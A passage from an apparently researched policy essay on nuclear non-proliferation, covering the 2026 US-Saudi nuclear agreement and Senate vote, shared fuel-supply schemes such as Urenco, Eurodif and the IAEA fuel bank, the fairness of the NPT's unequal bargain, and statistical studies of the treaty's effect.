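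That second claim has a serious argument behind it. The United States has consent rights only where it has supplied something. If Saudi Arabia bought Chinese reactors with no American technology in them, the United States would have no consent rights, and Saudi Arabia could lawfully enrich uranium under its existing safeguards agreement. The United States had asked for stricter terms for more than a decade without reaching an agreement. On this view, the realistic alternative to the present terms was a Saudi programme over which Washington had no influence.

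This argument supports selling reactors more than it supports offering enrichment. FDD found no public evidence that China or Russia had offered Saudi Arabia enrichment technology. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Russia's Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime, so it has a commercial reason to discourage customers from making their own fuel. The administration can answer that Saudi Arabia would not have signed without a path to enrichment, which is plausible given the history of the talks, but it then has to show that American influence justifies offering that path.

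The sales are not certain either. The agreement commits Saudi Arabia to using "qualified suppliers", but the two governments can add foreign companies to the list of these suppliers. Supporters of the American agreement with India also expected reactor sales, but no American company has sold India a reactor since that agreement was finalised in 2008.

### The case against

Critics worry most about the precedent. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, even as a black box. FDD warns that if it did, Russia and China might make similar offers to their own partners, and Turkey or Egypt might ask for the same. The prediction is speculative, but South Korea's reaction shows that governments and newspapers compare the terms offered to different countries.

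Saudi Arabia is also an unusual choice for an exception. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has repeatedly said that the kingdom would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran got one. Conor Donlevy, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, called this "a pretty clear statement of intent" in Responsible Statecraft's *Senate fails to block Trump’s Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). In its assessment, the administration acknowledges the threats but gives weight to later Saudi pledges to respect the treaty. There is no public evidence that Saudi Arabia has a weapons programme.

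A black-box plant would not fully resolve this concern, because Saudi Arabia could still seize it. The plant would also be exposed to attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, researchers attributed more than 1,200 attacks in the region between February and May 2026 to Iran and groups it backs.

The agreement also complicates American demands on Iran. The United States wants Iran to stop enriching and would like it to accept the Additional Protocol again. Iran has always objected to restrictions that other non-nuclear-weapon states do not face, and it could now point to Saudi Arabia, a rival with a path to enrichment and no Protocol. The United States can reply that Iran hid nuclear work from inspectors and that there is no evidence Saudi Arabia has done so. That justifies treating Iran more strictly, but it does not explain why Saudi Arabia should be exempt from the Protocol.

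The Emirates have a more specific claim, because a minute attached to their 2009 agreement provides that its terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those the United States gives other countries in the Middle East. If one of those countries gets better terms, the Emirates can ask for consultations on amending their agreement to match. They could plausibly ask for the same enrichment study as Saudi Arabia, and they would have a stronger case because they already have an Additional Protocol in force.

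The minute commits the United States only to consult about "the possibility of amending" the agreement, so the Emirates would not be released from their promise automatically, and the United States could insist on different terms. Refusing would be awkward, however, because the Emirates accepted the gold standard with this assurance. If they obtained an amendment, the Middle East would lose its main example of a state that renounced both technologies.

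### The vote of December 2026

Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley introduced a resolution to block the Saudi agreement in October. On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking it up. Three Republicans, Susan Collins, John Kennedy and Rand Paul, voted with every Democrat present to take it up, but the Democrat Chris Murphy was absent after a stroke. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had called for gold-standard terms in November 2025. He opposed the resolution, and its opponents argued that Saudi Arabia would turn to China if the agreement were blocked, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Senate narrowly blocks measure to stop Trump's civilian Saudi nuclear deal*.

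One more vote in favour would not have stopped the agreement, because the Senate would still have had to pass the resolution itself, the House would have had to do the same, and Trump could have vetoed it. A few days before the vote, *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, an institute that studies the Gulf states, predicted that the agreement would come into force later in December. White House officials still insisted that cooperation would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords. The agreement's text contains no such condition, so the administration would have to enforce it by other means, such as withholding export licences.

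Markey and Merkley said they would return to the issue after 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. By then the review period will probably be over, but Congress could still pass a law attaching conditions to exports under the agreement. It did this with China, making export licences depend on a certification that China was meeting nonproliferation conditions. A similar law could require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol before it received any enrichment technology, although Trump could veto that too.

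## Shared fuel supply in place of national plants

A country can run power reactors for decades without its own enrichment plant. Governments could put enrichment plants under joint or international control and guarantee fuel to every state that keeps its non-proliferation promises, instead of deciding which states may own plants. The idea is older than the treaty, and some people have adapted it for AI by proposing that states be given shared access to computing power.

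Shared fuel supply has taken three main forms. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own the fuel plants. In the 1970s several countries became joint owners of two European enrichment companies, Urenco and Eurodif, though not every owner received the technology. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails. This arrangement leaves the plants with their existing owners.

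| | 1946 plan | Urenco | Eurodif | IAEA fuel bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who owns it** | An international authority | The British and Dutch governments and two German utilities | France and its foreign partners | The IAEA |
| **Who operates it** | The authority | Urenco's management | France | Kazakhstan |
| **Who knows how to enrich** | The United States at first, then the authority | Britain, Germany and the Netherlands | France | Existing suppliers only |
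| **Who can cut off supply** | The authority | Any of the three governments | France | The IAEA and, in practice, countries on the transport route |

### The American plan of 1946

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) advised the US State Department to hand the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry to an Atomic Development Authority. The report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the chairmen of the two committees behind it. The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, a metal that can also be turned into bomb material, and would keep surveying for new deposits. It would release small amounts of nuclear material to individual countries for peaceful work.

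The consultants doubted that inspectors could police a world of national atomic industries. Inspection would be easier if a single authority were the only lawful owner of mines and enrichment plants, because any such facility outside its control would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty allows countries to have these facilities for peaceful purposes.

The plan also required a major concession from the United States, then the only country with the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal report accepted that American knowledge, and to some extent American plants, would eventually have to pass to the authority, but argued that this would only speed up the loss of a monopoly that would end anyway.

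Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto, so the plan failed, and nobody knows whether an international owner could have run the industry. The plants would still have been located in individual countries, whose governments could have seized them.

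### Urenco and Eurodif

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco mainly to save money, since none of them could enrich uranium competitively for its own reactors alone. Politics also mattered, because an enrichment plant in Germany was sensitive at the time. The partners therefore built the first German-owned capacity in the Netherlands, according to the IAEA's international expert group report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005).

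The British and Dutch governments now each hold a third of Urenco's shares, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE share the rest. According to Urenco's *Governance*, a Joint Committee of the British, Dutch and German governments supervises exports, technology transfers and changes of ownership but has no part in daily operations. The committee must decide by consensus (Carnegie Endowment, 2013), so one government can block a sale that the other two want.

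Urenco's three countries also depend on one another technically. A reorganisation in 1993, made for business reasons, concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and centrifuge research in Germany. A partner may leave the founding treaty on a year's notice and could keep running the plant on its territory, but it would struggle to make new centrifuges. This dependence is a real obstacle to misuse.

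Shared technology is also harder to keep secret. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the Urenco project and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. His network later supplied Iran.

France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran founded Eurodif in 1973. Its only plant, which closed in 2012, was in France. Each partner paid for a share of the plant and was entitled to the same share of its output, but only France knew how the process worked and operated the plant.

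The IAEA group considered this the better model for preventing proliferation, at least where the partners could not already enrich uranium, but it also saw why few such partners might join. When Eurodif had to replace its old technology with centrifuges, the other shareholders could not assess the technical risks and had to trust France's confidential judgement. Italy had taken a 23 percent share of the output, and when its reactor programme slowed down, it still had to accept and pay for uranium it could not use.

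### Iran's stake in Eurodif

According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to help build the Eurodif plant. In return, Iran could buy 10 percent of the plant's enriched uranium. It paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries. The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini's new government had no interest in nuclear power, and it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying.

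Iran wanted its loan back with interest, while France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. By 1991 the two sides had nearly settled, but Iran had become interested in nuclear power again. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*, French newspapers reported that Iran's foreign minister had asked for enriched uranium at the last moment. France said the old contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver any.

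The settlement at the end of 1991 gave Iran a total of $1.6 billion, and Iran remained a shareholder. It held 40 percent of the company Sofidif, which held 25 percent of Eurodif, so its indirect share was still 10 percent. But this was now only a financial investment. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) stated that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to the technology and "no right to take enriched uranium". By then France had also frozen Iran's dividends to comply with Security Council sanctions. Eurodif's French owner, Areva, said that Iran had never received "a single gram" of enriched uranium from France (Reuters, *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant*, 2009).

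Iran cites this history as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. The events of 1979 don't support that claim, because Iran cancelled the contract itself. The refusal in 1991 is better evidence. Iran was a member of the treaty, and the IAEA's Board did not find it in noncompliance until fourteen years later. France could point to an expired contract, and its caution looks wiser now that Iran's secret centrifuge work of the 1980s is known. Still, the country that operated the plant was able to refuse fuel to a part-owner.

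In the mid-2000s, Russia proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home and join a venture on Russian soil. Iran's response was mixed, and Arms Control Today suggests that the country's experience with Eurodif may help explain its reluctance.

### Why buyers distrusted the offers

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, appointed the expert group in June 2004. Its report, published the following February, suggested five steps:

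1. Strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts backed by governments.
2. Create international supply guarantees involving the IAEA, which might run a fuel bank.
3. Encourage countries to turn national plants into multinational ones voluntarily.
4. Build new plants under joint ownership or management, especially for whole regions.
5. If nuclear power expands much further, develop stronger regional or continental arrangements for the whole fuel cycle.

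None of this would have been compulsory. The group thought a ban on purely national plants would change the bargain in Article IV. Non-nuclear-weapon states would probably accept such a ban only if it applied to every country and the nuclear-weapon states took further steps towards disarmament. However, a country that accepted a supply guarantee would renounce enrichment and reprocessing plants for at least the length of the contract and would have to accept the Additional Protocol.

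Similar efforts had already failed. Between 1975 and 1987 the IAEA and the United Nations sponsored a series of studies and conferences on regional fuel centres, plutonium storage and guaranteed supply. Most of the proposals were technically feasible, but they failed, mainly because governments could not agree on what a country had to promise to take part.

Buyers were wary, partly because a supplier might stop deliveries to gain leverage in a dispute unrelated to weapons. Suppliers could promise to stand in for one another, but the uranium would remain in the countries that anxious buyers trusted least, and a government outside the sale might also hold consent rights over it. An IAEA guarantee would be more reassuring, but the agency's Board would have to approve it, so a buyer would have to satisfy 35 governments instead of one or a few. Many non-nuclear-weapon states also felt that the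 suppliers had already broken their promise of cooperation in Article IV.

Most buyers didn't need a guarantee of fuel supply. The IAEA group cites a Finnish power plant that over two years bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. A country with good political relations could do the same. The countries most likely to want a guarantee were on bad terms with the suppliers, and the guarantee would depend on those same suppliers.

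### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's Board approved a fuel bank in 2010. Donors including the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, contributed $150 million. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements* explains that the IAEA owns and controls the stock, while Kazakhstan operates the site under its own safety and security law.

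This arrangement meets one of the buyers' objections, because the uranium doesn't belong to a supplier government. Russia also pays for a separate reserve of 120 tonnes, which it offers through the IAEA but keeps in Russia.

A country can draw on the bank only if it cannot buy fuel on the world market. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA must have found no diversion of declared material. According to NTI, the Board must also not be considering any problem with the country's safeguards. Iran could not qualify today under these conditions. The director general makes the final decision.

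The bank is meant for supply interruptions with political causes, so someone has to decide why a contract failed. A commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2009) objected that the IAEA does not know the commercial terms of fuel contracts and is not competent to judge whether either party broke them. Such disputes normally go to arbitrators, who can take months or years, so the director general might have to act before anyone had established the facts.

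The bank also has physical limits. Its stock is enough for about one full core of a large reactor, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*. That would help one country through an interruption but could not replace a major supplier. The bank stores uranium in the chemical form that enrichment plants use, so a factory would still have to make it into fuel rods for the particular reactor. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA made an agreement with Russia to move the uranium through Russian territory.

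The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported that no country had asked for any of the reserve since it began operating in December 2019. This may only mean that the commercial fuel market works. It is harder to show that the bank has persuaded any country to forgo enrichment, which isn't a condition of applying for the fuel. Applicants also keep their right to build an enrichment plant.

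### A consortium that includes Iran

In 2025 negotiators returned to joint ownership as a way around the dispute over Iranian enrichment. RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program* reports that at talks in Oman on 11 May, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed a regional consortium with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and possibly the United States. Accounts differ on who came up with the idea. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) credits Oman, and Iran later said the idea had come from elsewhere.

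On 31 May, the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, sent Iran a written proposal for a consortium that would supply fuel to countries in the region under IAEA monitoring. Qatar and Turkey might also join. Iran would temporarily limit enrichment to 3 percent and stop using its underground plants for an agreed period. Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) reports these terms and adds that the proposal left the location of the shared plant unclear.

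That omission concealed the main disagreement, which was over where to put the plant. The United States wanted it outside Iran. A senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium in Iran might be worth considering, but that one based abroad was "certainly doomed to fail". Omani and Saudi officials discussed putting the plant on an island in the Persian Gulf, so that Iran could say it was still enriching and the United States could say that the work was not on Iranian soil. Iranian negotiators planned to ask for one of Iran's own islands, perhaps Kish or Qeshm, according to The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*. The United States could not then have said that the work was outside Iran.

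Location mattered because it determined which side would have to trust the other. If the plant were in Iran, the Iranian government could expel the foreign staff and keep the centrifuges. If it were in another country, Iran would depend on the host for fuel, as it had with Eurodif. Iran also refused to give up its national enrichment in exchange for a share in a consortium, so a shared plant would have added to Iran's own enrichment instead of replacing it.

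Another difficulty was that Iran already knew how to enrich uranium, whereas Eurodif could keep its partners from learning. Iran regarded sharing its technology with its neighbours as a concession, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran proposes partnership with UAE, KSA to enrich uranium* (2025). For anyone worried about proliferation, sharing it would be a drawback, since Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have no enrichment plants. The partners could avoid sharing it by letting only Iranians handle the centrifuges, but the foreign staff would then be less able to notice misuse.

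The Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 ended those talks. Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal* argued afterwards that a consortium had become the most compelling option for all sides. But the proposals reported in 2026 have focused on Iran's stockpile and limits on enrichment. In February, mediators suggested that Iran stop enriching for three years and send its uranium to a third country. In June, officials and commentators mentioned Kazakhstan, which hosts the fuel bank, as a possible custodian. Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), citing the broadcaster Al Arabiya, described a Qatari and Pakistani plan in November to let Iran enrich at home up to 3.67 percent.

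Iran sent the United States another proposal through Qatar in early November but did not disclose its contents, so a shared plant may still be under discussion. Higashi (2026), in *An Iran-US deal is still possible*, reports that the United States wants to settle everything at once, including inspections and the stockpile, while Iran prefers to go step by step. Saudi Arabia has less reason to share a plant with Iran because its agreement with the United States offers it a path to its own plant.

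## Whether the unequal bargain is fair

Iran, Saudi Arabia and South Korea have all promised not to build a bomb, and they argue about enrichment on that basis. Many governments have an older complaint about the five members that never had to make that promise. The treaty gives those five a lasting privilege because they tested a weapon before 1967. The other members accepted this in return for disarmament and help with civilian technology. The governments that complain say the other members have received too little of either, so their duty to abstain from nuclear weapons is now much weaker.

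In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, argued forcefully against the unequal bargain. India had tested five nuclear devices that May. Singh asked why India's weapons would be dangerous if nuclear weapons made the five recognized nuclear-weapon states safer. He wrote that India could accept disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone, but not a rule that divided states into nuclear haves and have-nots.

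Singh was complaining about who was protected by nuclear weapons as well as who had them. China had fought India in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later, and India had sought a foreign security guarantee without success. NATO's members, Japan and South Korea were protected by American nuclear weapons. Singh called these differing standards "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". This complaint is harder to answer than the one about the 1967 date, because forgoing the bomb is far more dangerous for some states than for others. India would have had to forgo it without the American guarantee that Japan had.

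Singh's argument for equal security, however, would also entitle Pakistan to a bomb, and in time any state with a nuclear-armed rival. Yet Singh condemned Chinese help for Pakistan's weapons programme as a flagrant violation of the treaty, so he wanted others to obey rules that he rejected for India. The South Asian magazine Himal carried a different objection, that India had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent" and then, by testing nuclear weapons, had joined the nuclear powers instead of opposing them.

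### What abstaining states gain

Defenders of the treaty reply that states without the bomb benefit most from it. Argentina and Brazil, for example, are each safer if the other has no nuclear weapons. Neither could secure this by unilaterally giving up the bomb. A rule that let both build nuclear weapons would treat them the same as the five recognized nuclear states but leave both worse off.

That is a good reason to join an unequal treaty, but it doesn't justify the inequality, since Argentina might be safer still if Britain had no bomb either. The benefit also depends on who the neighbours are. Syria told the treaty's 1995 conference that it could not agree to extend the treaty while Israel stayed outside. (Whether the treaty is what keeps neighbours from arming is a separate question.)

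Defenders can also point out that the treaty doesn't forbid the five to have nuclear weapons but gives them no right to keep those weapons. Its preamble lists "the liquidation of all their existing stockpiles" as a goal. Each of the five can veto a change to its legal class, but it could disarm without changing class. China, one of the five, told the 1995 conference that a permanent treaty did not mean a permanent prerogative to possess nuclear weapons.

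### How Article VI lost its urgency

The inequality troubled governments while they were still negotiating the treaty. Italy, an American ally, objected to the "second-class status" of non-nuclear states, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. In April 1967 Henry Owen, who ran policy planning at the US State Department, reported a wider fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) includes Owen's memorandum among declassified American records that show how the negotiators arrived at the treaty's only article on disarmament.

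The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. In September Mexico proposed a separate article that would have obliged the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" towards a ban on nuclear tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the elimination of existing stocks. The American delegation disliked the words "all speed", because later conferences might use them to accuse the nuclear powers of failing in their obligations. The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, saw no harm in an article on disarmament, since "we will be negotiating here for many years".

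The two powers removed the reference to speed and the list of goals. Alva Myrdal of Sweden protested that this considerably weakened the obligations, and she got a little of the language restored. In UNODA's text, Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It also calls for a treaty on general disarmament, which would cover conventional weapons.

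The five can therefore say, correctly, that they never promised to disarm by any date. But the vague wording is a poor defence against a charge of unfairness, because two of the five wrote it, partly to avoid being held to account. Even without a deadline, a government can break a promise to negotiate in good faith by refusing to negotiate or by negotiating with no intention of agreeing.

### The court's opinion and the arsenals

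The International Court of Justice (1996) read Article VI more strictly. The UN General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges could not decide whether it does in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. But they agreed unanimously that states must pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. In its reasoning, the court called this an obligation to achieve "a precise result".

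The opinion supports the critics, but less than they sometimes suggest. It was advisory, so it did not bind the five nuclear-weapon states. It set no deadline and did not declare possession of nuclear weapons unlawful. Article VI requires parties only to pursue negotiations, and *The Meaning of Article VI*, a legal study, still describes the exact scope of that duty as uncertain.

Both sides of the argument can cite warhead counts. In 1995 Malaysia's delegate pointed out that the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads, up from 38,700 in 1970, when the treaty took effect, and that the other three nuclear-weapon states had gone from 400 to almost 1,200. But Burr writes that by 2018 the United States and Russia had cut their arsenals to 85 percent below Cold War levels. SIPRI estimated that about 12,200 warheads remained in the world in January 2025, most of them Russian or American.

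The five have therefore taken some steps towards disarmament, but the reductions have lost their legal basis. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that China's build-up is accelerating and that France has announced that it will expand its nuclear programme.

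Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, concludes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, and the five would dispute his conclusion. The United States says it has proposed talks among all five. China replies that the country with the largest arsenal is trying to shift its responsibility onto others. Russia has offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. Because each government can cite an offer that another has not taken up, it is hard to show that any one of them is acting in bad faith. But no nuclear-armed states are negotiating limits or reductions with one another, and Article VI requires at least negotiation.

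### Consent and the extension of 1995

Every member chose to join the treaty, and some joined while objecting to it. Tanzania stayed out until 1991 because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it said so again when it joined. Such a state appears to have understood the terms, so a lack of understanding would be an odd reason to call the bargain invalid.

However, members had accepted a treaty with an initial term of 25 years, which a majority could extend. At the conference of April and May 1995, Canada proposed an indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, and eight more joined them. Indonesia and a smaller group wanted rolling periods of 25 years, so that members could keep judging how well the five nuclear-weapon states had performed. Under that plan, the next judgement would have been due in 2020.

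The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, announced that a majority clearly existed for indefinite extension and that no vote was necessary. He heard no objection. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows how thin the agreement was. Malaysia said that the decision lacked consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome. That is possible but hard to believe, because 111 of the 175 delegations had sponsored indefinite extension, and some twenty of them would have had to vote against their own proposal.

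Before the conference, Western diplomats had reported home that they did not have the votes. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020) helps explain why so many states signed the proposal, describing a campaign to collect sponsors and split the Non-Aligned Movement. The United States also approached the governments of Mexico and Venezuela and effectively silenced the diplomats behind their rival proposals. Most states had no part in drafting the final decisions.

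Historians disagree about how much this pressure explains. *A subtle call to greatness* attributes the result to American dominance after the Cold War, which allowed the United States to entrench a regime that many considered unjust. Onderco, in *Networked Nonproliferation*, objects that the United States could never have coerced all its opponents. Many states also needed little persuading. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, counted 78 states that explicitly supported indefinite extension in their opening statements.

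South Africa did much to win over the doubters by proposing that the conference adopt principles on disarmament alongside the extension. The nuclear-weapon states agreed to finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996 and to pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. The conference also strengthened its reviews of the treaty and endorsed a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. A Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability" (Kimball and Rydell, *The NPT in 1995*, 2020).

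The treaty's members made it permanent in 1995. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has still not come into force, and the Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Most states genuinely consented to the extension, but they gave up their best means of holding the five nuclear-weapon states to account in exchange for commitments that the five could neglect without losing anything. Indonesia had warned that indefinite extension would remove the urgency from Article VI, which covers disarmament.

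### The Review Conference of 2026

Accountability now depends mainly on the review conferences, which normally meet every five years and adopt their conclusions by consensus. The 2015 conference failed when the United States rejected a proposal for a meeting on the Middle East zone, and the 2022 conference failed when Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied at Zaporizhzhia. The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

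The immediate cause of the 2026 review conference's failure was a sentence in the last draft stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward, so no government had to block it publicly.

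The wording raised a separate fairness problem. Iran's promise under the treaty lasts only as long as its membership, so agreeing to "never" would have bound Iran permanently, which the treaty does not do to any member. The United States could answer, as it does about enrichment, that Iran's record makes it a different case.

The five had largely won the separate dispute over disarmament before the last day. They disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened, including a call for a successor to New START and the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The last draft called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. Other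 members kept the draft's support for the test ban despite American opposition.

The United States said it had been ready to accept that draft. Without the sentence on Iran, the conference might have adopted a document that required very little of the five nuclear-weapon states, though other disputes could also have blocked it. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the text had been weakened so much that many of the treaty's traditional supporters did not care whether it was adopted. The draft failed because of Iran's quarrel with the United States, but the dispute over disarmament left few members sorry to lose it.

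### Whether a broken promise releases the others

After the conference closed, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others would keep their obligations if the five neglected theirs. Her warning is reasonable as a political prediction, but it does not imply that the other states would be entitled to build bombs.

No clause in the treaty makes the promise not to build nuclear weapons conditional on disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states. More importantly, non-nuclear-weapon states owe that promise to one another as well as to the five. If Japan built a bomb because the United States had failed to disarm, it would break its word to the Philippines and Indonesia, which had done nothing wrong. The five's failure to disarm is a weak reason for other states to arm, though it is a strong reason to press the five and perhaps to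 refuse them new concessions such as stricter inspections.

Some members have seen the relationship as more conditional. In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995), the delegate of Belize, which supported indefinite extension, compared the five nuclear-weapon states to trustees of the world's security. In this comparison, the other states had granted the trust and could revoke it if the trustees broke its terms. This captures the moral position well, but under the treaty the other members can only withdraw individually and cannot act together to revoke the five's status.

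A state that wants to reject the inequality without building a bomb can also join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members and has no privileged class. Negotiators adopted it on 7 July 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. Disappointment over Article VI helped build support for it, and Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces the treaty partly to the court's opinion. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty binds only states that do not have the weapons.

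A state that joins the ban treaty can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in protest and still be legally bound not to arm. An H-Diplo roundtable (2024) cites work by Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer on withdrawal as a way to press for disarmament. The threat of withdrawal might embarrass the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, but it would also endanger what states without nuclear weapons value most, because a neighbour might leave in order to arm.

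### Weapons and fuel as separate grievances

Unequal access to fuel technology is a separate complaint. It comes from suppliers' rules and American agreements rather than the treaty's classes of states, so suppliers could remedy it without amending the treaty.

The two complaints also have different supporters. Indonesia raised both in 1995, arguing that export controls beyond the IAEA's safeguards reduced developing countries' access to nuclear energy. But concern about Article IV united Western, Eastern European and non-aligned states at that conference, according to the Acronym Institute. South Korea accepts that it may not have a bomb but objects to having worse fuel terms than Japan. India rejects its place in the treaty's classes, although the 2008 exemption gave it much of the nuclear trade it wanted.

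The argument that states benefit from their neighbours' restraint is weaker for fuel than for weapons. If Brazil has no bomb, Argentina is spared a nuclear-armed neighbour, but if Brazil also gave up its enrichment plant, Argentina would gain only more warning of a Brazilian bomb, and Brazil would lose an industry it is legally allowed to have. A government can reasonably accept the ban on weapons and still think the restrictions on fuel are too demanding.

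Reducing either inequality, in weapons or in fuel-making, could make the other harder to reduce. If every state that wanted an enrichment plant had one, more states would be close to a bomb, and the five nuclear-weapon states would have another reason to keep their weapons. If the five disarmed, any country with a large enrichment plant could be among the first to build new weapons, so a world without nuclear weapons would probably need stricter control of fuel-making than today's does. Those controls could at least apply to every country, including the five.

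## Whether the structure slowed the spread of the bomb

States that gave up nuclear weapons gain from the treaty if it also keeps their neighbours from building them. Nine states have the bomb in 2026, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Six states built a bomb in the 25 years before the treaty took effect. Four have done so in the 56 years since: India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons.

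Of the eight new nuclear powers that Robert McNamara had expected by 1973, only China and Israel had the bomb by then. India and South Africa followed, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never did. This gap doesn't prove that the treaty worked, because the forecast may have been wrong. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that forecasters assumed the barriers were technological and not political. They were in effect counting every country that could build a bomb, including those that would choose not to.

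There are four main explanations for the low number of nuclear-armed states. The treaty may have held governments to a promise they would otherwise have broken. The superpowers may have protected some states and threatened others until they gave up the idea of building a bomb. Export controls may have kept the technology out of reach. Or most governments may never have wanted a bomb, in which case the structure made little difference.

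### The treaty and the states that chose to join it

No country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. North Korea diverted plutonium while it was a member but tested its first bomb only after announcing its withdrawal.

This record would look much the same if the treaty had no effect and only states uninterested in the bomb had joined. Mexico, Bolivia and Senegal ratified early. They were at peace with their neighbours and stood to gain American fuel for research reactors, so they would probably have stayed without a bomb anyway. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because the reasons states choose to join or stay out also affect whether they would build a weapon. Assigning membership at random would avoid the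 problem, but nobody can do that.

Other members may have wanted a bomb but signed under pressure from allies, and then found that inspections made it harder to build one. A government can also inherit a promise it would not have made. Iran joined under the Shah, and its present rulers have to weigh the alarm that leaving would cause. We can't tell these cases from Bolivia's by looking at the membership records, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it.

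Earlier research did not settle the question. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected thirteen statistical studies, of which six linked membership to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Their own study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tries to deal with selection directly. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes the method:

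1. The unit of comparison is one country in one year, such as Japan in 1980.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances.
3. Fuhrmann and Lupu pair a member with a non-member that looks very similar in the model, including in its estimated likelihood of ratifying.
4. They then compare how often the members and the non-members pursued or acquired nuclear weapons.

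One estimate is that a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member. Members were also less likely to acquire them.

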